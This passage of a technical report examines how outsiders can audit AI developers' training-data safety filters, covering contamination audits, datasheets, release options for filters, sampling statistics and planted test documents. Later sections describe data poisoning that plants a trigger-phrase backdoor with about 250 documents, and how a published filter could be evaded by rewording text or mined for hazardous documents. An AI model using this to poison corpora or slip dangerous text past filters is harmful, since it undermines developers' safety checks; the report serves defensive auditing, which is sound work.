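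In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the post-training data and a random 1 percent of the pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", which such a program would miss. These are training examples that reword a test question, pose a more general version of it, or supply the idea needed to solve it.

They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They compared every test question *q* with every training text *t* by their cosine similarity:

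similarity = (q · t) / (|q| × |t|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A language model then judged a selection of the closest pairs, and a stronger model checked the pairs that the first one flagged. Converting the 260 GB of text took about two days on eight graphics processors, which a small research group can afford.

They found duplicates for all the questions in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 percent of the questions in a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. When they ran the Olmo team's cleaning method on these duplicate pairs, it removed only 5.8 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1 percent of the MBPP pairs. Methods from OpenAI and Anthropic performed similarly. All the methods combined caught 10.9 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6 percent of the MBPP pairs.

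These numbers are reliable as counts of similar problems. The auditors labeled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates. It missed up to 30 percent of one kind of real duplicate, so the true numbers may be higher. It is less clear whether all of these similar problems should count as contamination. For example, programmers often write functions that flatten a nested list for their own purposes, and writing one is also an MBPP exercise. A developer could hardly remove every such function without removing a lot of ordinary code.

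Spiesberger and colleagues therefore tested whether duplicates affect scores. They reworded half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, and mixed the reworded versions into data for further training. They added four duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated from MBPP. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than versions trained without duplicates. For Olmo, part of this gap arose because the version trained without duplicates scored lower than before. The duplication rate also came from MBPP, whose problems are unusually common in code, whereas the auditors found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that reworded questions can inflate scores, but it doesn't establish how much they inflated Olmo 3's.

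The audit also found that at least 49.5 percent of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the Olmo team used to evaluate its models, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The team has since fixed this mistake. Because reinforcement learning comes after midtraining, an auditor who checked only the midtraining data would have missed the problem.

Nobody could have done this audit on a closed model. The researchers warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, and that criticizing only the developers who publish their data gives other developers a reason to withhold theirs.

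### Re-running, rebuilding and reproducing

Outsiders can re-run a developer's pipeline on the same input, rebuild the corpus by collecting its contents again, or reproduce the model by training a new one. Each has its own obstacles, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

Re-running the pipeline is the most useful of these for checking a filter, because the auditor can compare the counts at each step. It requires the unfiltered text, which developers don't always keep. LAION did not save its raw data, according to its datasheet. RedPajama's second version, by contrast, provides mostly unfiltered text from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. About half of it comes with 46 quality measurements for each document, so anyone can try a cut-off and see what it would remove.

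Cost is the other obstacle. Processing one snapshot for C4 cost thousands of dollars, and Olmo 3's pipeline started with 104 snapshots. An auditor could save money by re-running a safety filter on a random sample, since these filters usually process each document separately. Sampling wouldn't work for deduplication, which compares documents across the whole corpus.

Rebuilding a corpus gets harder over time because the web changes. LAION distributed links instead of images, partly because it didn't own the images' copyright, and its datasheet doesn't guarantee that the links will keep working. It estimated that 1,228 of the 2,236 links it removed in the cleanup were already dead. A link that still works may lead to a different image. LAION computed a hash of each original image in early 2023, so users can detect a replacement, but they can't recover the original from its hash.

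Some of these losses are intentional. LAION told people that if they deleted a picture from the website hosting it, it would disappear from the dataset too. That protects their privacy, but two people who download the dataset a year apart will get different images. Opt-outs have a similar effect. The Apertus team applied websites' recent crawling restrictions to pages that Common Crawl had saved years earlier. If an auditor repeated this with today's restrictions, sites that had since opted out would be missing, and the auditor's document counts wouldn't match the team's even if the team had reported them correctly.

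Developers may have to remove copyrighted material from a corpus after releasing it, as RedPajama's team did with the pirated Books3 collection. Removing the logic puzzles from Olmo's data corrects it for the next developer who uses it, but an auditor studying the model that trained on them needs the old version. A developer can keep both versions available when the removed material is test questions, but not when it is links to abuse images, so an auditor studying a model trained on the original LAION-5B would have to work from the cleaned version.

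Reproducing the model is the most expensive of the three. The RedPajama team used 3,072 graphics processors to train its 7-billion-parameter model. Few auditors could afford to do that once, and they might need several runs because training is partly random. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the documents unless the developer publishes it. Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.3 and 3.3 billion parameters three times each on the same kinds of data, changing the random seed. The standard deviation of the average test scores across runs ranged from under 0.1 to 1.4 points. A reproduced model could therefore score a point lower than the original despite training on exactly the same text. It could also match the original's score after training on a corpus that still contained the dangerous documents.

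## What datasheets and published filter code would let an auditor check

A developer that keeps its corpus private can still publish its filter code or a datasheet, which is a document that answers a set list of questions about a dataset. An auditor can run the code on other text and compare the datasheet with other evidence.

### The questions on a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting every dataset the way the electronics industry documents components, with a sheet listing each one's operating characteristics and test results. Its template has about 50 questions in seven groups, from why the dataset was created to who maintains it.

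Only three questions in the datasheet template are about processing. Creators say whether they cleaned, processed or labeled the data, whether they saved the raw data, and whether the software they used is available. The last two matter a great deal to an auditor, who needs both the raw data and the software to rerun a filter. A few questions elsewhere in the template also bear on safety filtering. They cover whether the data include offensive or threatening material, whether the dataset is a sample of a larger one, whether there is a list of known errors, and whether older versions will stay available.

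A developer could conscientiously answer every question in the datasheet template without reporting how many documents it removed or how many unwanted ones it missed. One question covers information missing from individual items, but it excludes anything removed on purpose.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed another format, data statements, for language datasets in 2018. The original version had nine elements, including the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety and the speakers' demographics (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, *Data Statements*, 2024). A safety filter would fit under the reasons for choosing the texts, but that element covers reasons, not measurements. Data cards are shorter summaries, and Hugging Face encourages people who upload datasets to write something similar.

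Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) added fields for how creators collected, labeled and processed the data, and for biases, limitations and personal information. Because the field names are fixed, a program could place the processing descriptions from a hundred releases side by side, or show what changed between two. It could not easily judge the descriptions, because creators write them as free text. People also find them hard to judge. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) had annotators check AI-written Croissant entries against their source papers. The annotators' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 on whether a dataset receives regular updates and 0.46 on how its creators had processed the data.

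### How completely people fill them in

Arda and colleagues also recorded which of Croissant's 30 fields the papers covered. Among 102 papers on popular datasets, 94 percent described cleaning or formatting and 95 percent listed limitations. Only 51 percent included a plan for maintaining the data, and 30 percent mentioned sensitive information.

The results are much worse on the pages where people download the data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined those pages for 100 popular datasets on four sites. The pages described sampling, cleaning or labeling for 39 percent of the datasets. Three pages mentioned biases or content that might be offensive or threatening. None listed corrections made after release or explained what happened to older versions.

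The two studies covered different datasets, but part of the gap probably comes from where the researchers looked. Creators describe their processing in the paper and don't repeat it next to the data. They usually don't update the paper when the dataset changes, so it can end up describing a version that nobody downloads anymore. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that people may make harmful decisions based on outdated documentation.

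Less popular datasets often have no documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9 percent of the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 had a card with any text. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 percent had text in every recommended section, but the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1 percent of the words.

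Making documentation compulsory helps, up to a point. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring Croissant files for new datasets in 2025. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted to its dataset track had a retrievable file. Of the 71 that didn't, 69 had no public address for their data. Much of this success is probably due to hosting sites, which can generate Croissant files automatically, but only with the structural details that software can read from the data files. A private pretraining corpus has no hosting site, and software can't tell from the remaining documents what a filter removed. In 2026, NeurIPS also made the responsible-AI fields compulsory, which people have to write themselves.

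Datasheet answers can be poor even when they are compulsory. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) complain that authors often give vague answers and that reviewers lack the time and tools to question them. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) review 59 publications in *From Reflection to Repair*, and say one reason these formats have been adopted slowly is that the work falls on individuals whose employers may not value it. They add that nobody could document every page of a web crawl. This is less of a problem for safety filtering, because the developer would be describing one filter instead of a billion pages.

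### A claim that someone can later disprove

Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". The developer writes the answers, so an auditor who reads them learns only what the developer is willing to state, and even a complete datasheet could be entirely false.

A datasheet is still better than a vague sentence in a system card, because specific answers are easier to disprove. If a developer writes that version 2.0 of its classifier ran on all synthetic data, a research paper, a court filing or a former employee could show that it didn't. An auditor can also check the answers against one another. OpenAI's EU summary, for example, gave a crawling date earlier than the company's founding. And when every developer has to answer the same questions, an auditor can easily see which ones a developer left blank.

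The wording of the questions affects how much of this an auditor gets. When Gebru's team tested an early version with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics that were grouped together, so the researchers moved those questions into other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about facts. A safety datasheet should do the same. For example, it should ask how many documents the filter removed, which has an answer that can be wrong, rather than whether the filtering was adequate, which invites a yes.

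### A safety datasheet, filled in

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that datasheets would need only a few more questions to document security well. The example below extends a datasheet in a similar way to cover safety filtering. The model and all the numbers are invented, and the target comes from the checkable claim at the start of this report.

| Field | Answer | What could show it to be false |
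|---|---|---|
| Target definition | Laboratory methods for making a pathogen more transmissible; excludes vaccine trials and disease surveillance | Removed documents that the definition excludes |
| Filter version | Keyword list 2.1, then classifier 2.0, with a published hash of each file | A released file with a different hash |
| Threshold | Remove a document if any part of it scores above 0.5 | Settings in the developer's code or logs |
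| Stages covered | Pretraining, midtraining and synthetic data; not the conversations used in later training | Evidence that the model trained on a text the filter rejects |
| Removal counts | 6 million of 2 billion pretraining documents and 500,000 of 100 million midtraining documents, after deduplication | The developer's logs |
| Known misses | Caught 940 of 1,000 test documents in English, but 610 of 1,000 in Spanish translation | A rerun on the same test documents |
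| Inherited from version 1 | Web pages from before 2025, which only classifier 1.0 has checked | The datasheet for version 1 |

The last two answers are the most informative and the ones a developer would least like to give. The Spanish result suggests that a multilingual corpus still contains many of the documents the filter targets. Someone who read only the English result would think the filter caught 94 percent of them. Islam and Zaman found in their audit that readers could not tell whether a developer's older description still applied. The inheritance field addresses that problem, and here it shows that part of the corpus never went through the current filter.

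An outsider with the right files could check the filter's hash and the test results, but could not confirm the removal counts without the logs or the corpus. The datasheet does not give the number of dangerous documents left in the corpus, and the developer would have to estimate that number from a sample.

Only the developer can fill in most of these fields, and it should do so during the work. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a version for translation data, notes that an expert documenting a dataset will rarely know much about how its creators collected and processed it. The finished datasheet would fit on a page, and the developer could include it in the optional field of its EU summary.

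### Running a filter without the corpus

If the developer also publishes the filter's keyword list, classifier weights, threshold and connecting code, the auditor can learn a lot about what the filter does, even without the corpus.

An auditor can find some problems just by reading the filter rules. O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms from their blocklist. The sample includes the names of viruses and laboratory techniques, but also "microcephaly", a birth defect, and "aedes albopictus", a mosquito that can spread Zika. Their strong filter dropped every document with at least two listed terms, so it would have dropped a public-health page that mentioned both in a warning to pregnant women.

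The auditor can then run the filter on a public crawl, read what it removes and compare the removal rate with the developer's figure. If the developer reported 0.3 percent and the auditor gets 4 percent, the developer should explain the difference. It may have an innocent cause, such as different sources, text extraction or deduplication.

This comparison depends on having every setting. O'Brien's two-step filter removed about 5 percent of the documents in the later training stage with a threshold of 0.0105, but 2 percent with a threshold of 0.5. The comparison also depends on having the code. Many documents were too long for the classifier to read at once, so the researchers split them into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A developer that used the same weights and threshold but scored only the first chunk would miss a dangerous method described later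 in the document.

To measure recall, the auditor needs documents that experts have labeled as dangerous, but doesn't need the corpus. O'Brien's labeled documents were nearly all scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. An auditor could add kinds of text that the developer never tried, such as translations, forum posts and badly scanned pages.

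Precision is harder to measure this way because it depends on how much harmless text is in the test. O'Brien's blocklist had a precision of 58 percent on a test set drawn from research collections and 44 percent on the one that included web pages, but its recall hardly changed. An auditor's test therefore gives a better estimate of the filter's recall on the developer's real corpus than of its precision, provided the test documents resemble the dangerous ones in that corpus.

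The auditor can also check whether the filter is unfair to certain people or subjects by comparing the pages it drops with those it keeps, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4's blocklist. With a biology filter, an auditor could compare how often it removes news about Ebola from West African and European papers, or run it on forums for people with HIV. If it removed most of the forum posts, the developer would have a reason to fix it unrelated to weapons.

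### Did the published filter run?

These tests would give the same results if the developer had published a strict filter and then trained on unfiltered text. An auditor can use the code to check what the filter would do to a document, but has to rely on the developer's statements for several facts about what happened to the corpus.

An auditor can't confirm from published filter code alone that the developer ran that version on the real corpus, or which threshold it used. A team might loosen the filter shortly before training because the model needs more biology data, and leave the old setting in the public code. The developer might also have filtered the main web crawl but not the synthetic data or a collection of scientific papers that it bought later. Even an honest developer can misreport what it filtered if different teams prepare different stages.

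A published filter makes one outside test more useful. Suppose an auditor gets the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a virology paper. If the filter were private, the developer could reply that it was never meant to remove that paper. Because it is public, the auditor can run it on the paper and on every other copy of the passage they can find online. If the filter rejects all of them, the model probably learned the passage from text that the filter never processed. The auditor can't rule out an unknown copy that the filter would have kept, and models memorize so few rare documents that this test will seldom find anything.

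### Who could misuse a published filter

Publishing a filter could help people get dangerous text into a future corpus. They could replace the listed keywords with synonyms, or run the classifier on their own computers and rewrite a passage until its score fell below the threshold. They could not affect a model that has already been trained. A developer could also reduce the risk by publishing a filter only after replacing it, though a replacement trained on similar examples would probably have similar weaknesses.

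The worry about evasion is not very convincing when a filter is meant to keep out dangerous knowledge, because the evader must already have the text. Pasting that text into a prompt or training an open-weight model on it would be easier than putting it on a website and hoping a crawler collects it, which is slow and uncertain. The training can take little compute even if the model's developer filtered its data. Evasion is a more serious worry for filters against data poisoning, because the attacker's goal is to get planted text into the corpus.

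A published filter is probably more dangerous as a search tool. Anyone could run the classifier on a public crawl and sort the documents by score to get a list of what the developer considered most hazardous. A more accurate filter would produce a better list. How much this would help an attacker depends on how the filter was built. O'Brien's team derived its blocklist from papers on stand-in subjects, and anyone who registers can get those papers, so the list reveals little. If weapons specialists had labeled the training examples, the classifier could contain judgments that an amateur could not make.

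A developer can respond to these risks by releasing the filter only to people it has vetted, or by keeping the filter private and publishing test results.

| | Full release | Gated release | Test results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test the filter | Anyone | Vetted testers | The developer |
| New languages and kinds of document | Anyone can try them | Testers can try them | Only if the developer chooses to |
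| Confirming a disputed result | Anyone can rerun it | Another vetted tester can | Outsiders can't |
| Risk of misuse | Highest | Depends on the vetting and on leaks | Low |

Researchers have already combined these options. O'Brien's team released its filtering code and models but withheld its filtered pretraining data out of caution. WMDP shares its hazardous-biology papers with people who register, but not the keywords used to keep those subjects out of a companion set of harmless papers.

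Publishing only test results helps an auditor least, because the developer chooses the test. O'Brien's precision figures show how much that choice can matter, and a developer could leave out the test set with the worse result. Results on a public test set would be better, though a developer could tune its filter to that set.

For filters that target dangerous subjects, it is probably best to make only part of the filter public. The developer could publish the code that splits documents, counts keywords, combines scores and applies the threshold, since it would be of little use to an attacker. Vetted testers could get the keyword list and the weights, and publish error rates for each language and type of document. This works only if the developer can't choose friendly testers or block results it dislikes. Filters for spam or sexual content would be much less dangerous if used as search tools,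 so full release makes more sense for them.

### "Data information" in open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires developers to provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to release the training data itself. This information includes where all the data came from, even data the developer can't share, and how the developer selected, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that others can download or buy, and publish the code it used for processing and filtering.

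The open-source definition is stricter about filtering than the other formats. A developer can complete a datasheet by answering that its software isn't available, and Croissant has a field for describing processing but doesn't require the code. Under the open-source definition, an auditor would get the description, the filter code, and directions to some of the original text. The definition doesn't specifically require removal counts or error rates, but an auditor could use the code and the public sources to measure some of them.

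However, "substantially equivalent" is a loose standard for a safety filter. The RedPajama team had to guess many details of Llama 1's data and still trained a model with fairly similar scores. A filter that removes 0.3 percent of documents would affect ordinary test scores even less, so someone could build an apparently equivalent system from a description that left the filter out.

The definition also conflicts with gated release, because it has no exception for filters that are dangerous to publish. A developer that gave its biology filter only to vetted testers would probably not meet the definition, even if those testers published detailed error rates. Yet a developer could meet it by publishing a filter that nobody had tested.

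## What removal statistics and sample audits would let an auditor check

A filter's removal rate is the easiest statistic for a developer to publish about it, but an auditor can learn very little from that rate alone. To estimate how many dangerous documents remain, someone has to read a sample of what the filter kept, or test the filter on documents whose contents they already know.

### One removal rate, three filters

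Take an invented corpus of 1 billion documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. A filter removes 8 percent of the corpus, or 80 million documents, and catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones. The number left behind is

residual = N × p × (1 − recall)

where N is the number of documents and p is the share that is hazardous, here 1 in 100,000. The residual is 1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05, or 500 documents. The filter's precision is 9,500 out of 80 million, or about 0.012 percent, so nearly everything it removed was harmless.

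Two much worse filters could have the same removal rate:

| Filter | Documents removed | Hazardous documents caught | Recall | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described above | 80 million | 9,500 | 95 percent | 500 |
| One that removes documents at random | 80 million | about 800 | 8 percent | about 9,200 |
| One aimed at the wrong subject | 80 million | 0 | 0 percent | 10,000 |

A developer could truthfully report "we removed 8 percent of documents" in all three cases. An auditor can use the removal rate to disprove a claim only if the rate is extremely low. A filter that removed 5,000 documents from this corpus could not have caught more than half of the hazardous ones, but the auditor would need a rough estimate of how many hazardous documents there were to know that.

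A high removal rate may reflect an inaccurate classifier rather than thoroughness, with the developer removing more data to make up for the classifier's errors, as in one experiment in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*. O'Brien and colleagues got removal rates from 0.94 to 8.42 percent on the same 410 million pretraining documents by changing the filter.

### Reading what the filter kept

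To estimate how much hazardous material a filter missed, an auditor has to sample the documents it kept. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic looked first at the documents their filter removed, but *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that reading removed documents, however many, can't put any useful limit on what a filter missed. Two corpora could have identical sets of removed documents while one still contained a million hazardous documents and the other none.

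Suppose the auditor draws n of those documents at random and finds nothing hazardous. They can then be 95 percent confident that the hazardous share is below about

upper bound = 3 / n

If a share q of the documents is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n × q is about 3. The chance of finding at most one falls to 5 percent when n × q is about 4.7, and the chance of finding at most two does so at about 6.3.

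An auditor could easily find no hazardous documents in a sample of 100,000 even if the filter had caught nothing. A clean sample of that size gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, or 27,600 hazardous documents among the 920 million that the hypothetical filter kept. That is more than the 10,000 in the whole corpus before filtering.

If 500 in a billion documents are hazardous, an auditor would have to read about 6 million to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. Skipping the 80 million removed documents in this example lowers that to 5.5 million, which would take one person about 46 years of full-time work at one minute per document.

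Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that an auditor who makes no assumptions has to read on the order of N₀ / m documents to rule out m missed documents among N₀ kept ones, whatever procedure they use. This holds even if they choose each document based on the earlier ones and have already read everything the filter removed.

Estimating recall requires reading even more documents. Lawyers have long had this problem, because each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents and show that it found nearly all the relevant ones. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives a required sample of about 38,500 documents to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points when 1 percent of documents are relevant. The required sample grows in inverse proportion to the share of relevant documents, so it would be about 38.5 million if 1 in 100,000 were relevant.

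Small samples also tend to make a search look more complete than it was. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the example of a search that returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. Its true recall is 25 percent. If reviewers read 100 documents from each group, their recall estimates will average 31 percent. About one time in 20, they will find nothing relevant in the sample of documents left behind and estimate recall at 100 percent. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to read less. A developer that reports finding no hazardous documents should always say how many it read.

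*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses legal vendors of grossly exaggerating how accurately they can estimate recall from samples. It also criticizes them for testing only their classification software and not the keyword search that comes before it. A developer with a two-step filter could make the same mistake by testing only the classifier. If a keyword list catches 98 percent of hazardous documents and passes them to a classifier that catches 95 percent of those, the whole filter's recall is 93 percent.

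### Where small samples work

Much smaller samples are enough to find common faults. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited 205 language-specific text collections from five public datasets. Its 51 volunteers checked 100 random lines from each collection, marking whether each line was real text in the right language and, in translation datasets, whether the translation was correct.

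In 15 collections, none of the sampled lines was usable, so by the rule above, usable text probably made up at most about 3 percent of each. In 87 collections, less than half of the sample was usable. The volunteers read between 0.00004 and 0.002 percent of the sentences in each dataset. They also used their labels to test a filter that removes text in the wrong language. The filter raised the median share of good sentences in the noisiest collections from 13.8 to 43.9 percent, but it reduced recall by 77.5 percent.

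These faults had gone largely unreported because people had judged the datasets as a whole. In mC4, one of the five datasets, 72 percent of sentences were correct in the average language. Weighted by the size of each language, the figure was 93 percent, because most of the text was in a few large languages with almost no errors. A safety filter's average recall could hide a similar problem, so an audit should sample each major language separately. But 100 lines would be too few to reliably find weapons text. Even if one document in 1,000 were hazardous, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 90 percent of the time.

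### Using the filter's scores to choose what to read

An auditor can reduce the reading by concentrating on documents that the filter nearly removed. Most classifiers give each document a score, so the auditor can sort the kept documents into score bands and read a larger share of the suspicious ones. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Webber gives the estimate for each band s as

estimate = Nₛ × rₛ / nₛ

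where Nₛ is the number of documents in the band, nₛ is the number the auditor reads and rₛ is the number of those that are hazardous. The auditor then adds up the bands. The filter in the table below removes anything that scores above 0.5, and all the numbers are invented.

| Score | Documents kept | Documents read | Hazardous documents found | Each find counts as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
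| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2 million | 20,000 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 18 million | 180,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Below 0.01 | 900 million | 100,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 0 |

The auditor reads 300,000 documents instead of 5.5 million and arrives at an estimate of 500. The estimate is rough because it is based on only five finds. Because of sampling chance, the true number in the first two bands could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,170.

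The lowest band is a much bigger problem. If the auditor samples 100,000 documents from it and finds no hazardous ones, the upper bound for the band is still 27,000 hazardous documents. A single find would have raised the total estimate from 500 to 9,500. The auditor saves work only by assuming that the classifier rarely gives a hazardous document a very low score. If the classifier doesn't work on Finnish text, for example, every hazardous document in Finnish could be in the lowest band.

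The auditor can test this assumption by sorting the documents with a different classifier, preferably one trained on different examples. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their experiments on suppressing medical knowledge used one classifier both to select training data and to build some of the tests, so those tests may miss what the classifier missed.

Sorting also requires a score for every kept document, but O'Brien's two-step filter scored only documents with at least two blocklisted terms. For a filter like this, the auditor could sort by the number of blocklisted terms instead and sample most heavily from documents with exactly one.

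### Planting test documents

A developer can measure recall with much less work by putting known hazardous documents into the raw data and counting how many the filter removes. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend this for detecting tampering with a filter. If the filter catches 950 of 1,000 planted documents, its recall on documents of that kind is 95 percent, plus or minus about 1.4 points. The number of planted documents doesn't have to grow as real hazardous documents become rarer. To support a claim of at least 99.9 percent recall, the developer would need about 3,000 planted documents and no misses.

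Planted documents go through the developer's real text extraction and settings, so they test the filter as it ran, which an auditor can't do by running a published filter on public text. Someone has to keep a list of the planted documents and remove any that survive, or the model will train on them. The documents must also differ from one another and from the rest of the corpus. Otherwise, the deduplication step might delete them and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the filter had caught them.

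The test result depends on who writes the documents. In Chen's experiment, scores on documents written by Claude poorly predicted how well the filters worked on real data. Real documents collected by experts would make a better test. The team running the filter shouldn't know which documents are in the test.

Anthropic accidentally tested its classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It had added the classifier to its monitoring of Claude, and staff who didn't know about it sent Claude deliberately alarming prompts during routine safety testing. The classifier flagged them, though Anthropic gave no count. This classifier screens conversations rather than training data, but a developer could test a pretraining filter in much the same way by planting documents.

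A published recall figure can mislead if the developer chose test documents the filter was bound to catch. The recall of O'Brien's blocklist rose from 98.02 to 98.21 percent when the team added web pages to its test. The team had drawn those pages only from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them, and the 1,027 hazardous pages among them account for the entire increase. The test never measured how often the blocklist misses hazardous pages in ordinary web text, which made up most of the corpus.

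Recall alone doesn't give the residual, because the auditor also needs to know how many hazardous documents there were. They can estimate how many the filter caught from a sample of the removed documents, and then calculate

residual = number caught × (1 − recall) / recall

If the filter caught 9,500 documents with a recall of 95 percent, it missed 500.

Comparing two filters that work differently can also give an estimate of how many hazardous documents both missed, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose one filter catches 900 hazardous documents, another catches 800, and 720 documents are caught by both. The second filter caught 80 percent of what the first one did. If it also catches 80 percent of all hazardous documents, there are 1,000 in total, and both filters missed 20. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted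 Review* (2024) applies a more elaborate estimator of population size to document review and reports good results in simulations. The two-filter estimate will be too low if both filters tend to miss the same documents, which is likely if both were trained on scientific papers in English.

### Who draws the sample

A developer that draws its own sample can draw several and report the cleanest. Even if each sample is large enough to have a 95 percent chance of containing a hazardous document, a developer that draws 14 samples has about an even chance of getting at least one that contains no hazardous documents. It could also exclude a source that it knows is bad.

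The developer can prevent both kinds of suspicion by finalizing a numbered list of all the documents and then letting the auditor supply the random number that determines which ones to read. The developer needs a separate list for each stage of training. If the developer repeats some documents during training, as the Olmo team did, the auditor should give those documents a proportionally higher chance of selection.

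Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that the filter and the audit rules must be final before anyone looks at the labels. Otherwise a developer could read the sample, adjust the filter until it caught every hazardous document in it, and announce that the sample was clean. The filter might have improved only on those documents, and the auditor would need a new sample to check whether it had improved on others.

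### Who labels it, and what they disagree about

Kreutzer's team had one person label each line, then checked some of the labels by having people who didn't speak the language label the same lines again. On one dataset of translations, the non-speakers agreed with the speakers on 66 percent of lines when choosing among six categories, and on 79 percent when deciding only whether a line was correct. On another dataset, which had no translations to judge, they agreed on 98 percent. Reading 100 lines took from under two minutes to two hours.

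Deciding whether a virology paper would help someone build a weapon is much harder, and hazardous documents are so rare that even a very small error rate matters. If a labeller wrongly marks one harmless document in 10,000 as hazardous, a sample of 5.5 million documents will produce about 550 false finds alongside the three or so real ones. A second expert therefore has to check every document marked hazardous.

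The auditor can estimate how often the first labeller misses hazardous documents by mixing in some that experts have already judged hazardous, without anyone rereading the other 5.5 million documents. If the labeller recognizes only 80 percent of those mixed in, the upper bound from a clean sample must rise by a quarter.

A language model could read the documents first, and people would then read only the ones it flagged. Even a model too expensive to run on a whole corpus might be affordable here, since 5.5 million documents would be only 0.6 percent of what the invented filter kept. The model would need testing on known hazardous documents, especially if the developer had used a similar model to train the filter.

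For some subjects, the only people qualified to label the documents work for governments. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with a US agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from the agency's examples, and the agency checked whether the classifier had scored them correctly.

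The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Developers rarely publish figures this specific, but the test was easier than real use. Judging by Anthropic's figures, nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, whereas such conversations are rare among real users. If the test had included 100 harmless prompts, the classifier could have flagged none of them and still had a false-alarm rate of 3 percent. After Anthropic started using it, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

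An agency could also help label training data. Artificial documents would be enough only for measuring recall. To estimate how many hazardous documents remain in a corpus, the agency's experts would have to read real documents from it.

### Limits on showing the documents

A developer can't simply publish the sample so that everyone can check the labels. Most of the documents would be harmless, but many would be under copyright and some would contain personal information. The hazardous ones would be the most dangerous to publish, because experts would have identified them as useful for building weapons, and publishing only their web addresses would be almost as dangerous.

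The public would have to rely on counts from labellers who had read the documents under a confidentiality agreement. For each document they counted, the labellers could also publish its language, its general type (such as a paper or a forum post) and how serious they judged it. One complete set of instructions may matter more than hundreds of documents that only touch on the subject.

If outsiders can't read the documents, they need a reason to trust the people who label them, so the labellers' independence matters more. The developer's own staff are not ideal labellers, because their model can't launch until the audit is finished. A developer that deletes its training data after use, as Aleph Alpha says German law requires, would have to give independent labellers access before the deletion.

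### How many leftover documents matter

Nobody has established how many hazardous documents a corpus can contain before a model becomes dangerous. The best-measured number comes from research on a different problem, data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100.

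Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. Larger models trained on far more clean text, but this didn't dilute the effect. That is a good reason for developers to report the residual as a number of documents, since almost any residual looks negligible as a percentage.

All the planted documents taught the same simple trick, while 250 documents about dangerous biology might each cover a different fact. A model might need many more than 250 of them to learn anything useful, or might learn a crucial step from a few, so 250 can't serve as a safety limit for weapons knowledge.

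An attacker can also make up for a good filter by planting more documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. An attacker would have to plant about 250,000 documents to get 250 past it, and Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those 250,000 would still be only 0.00029 percent of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens.

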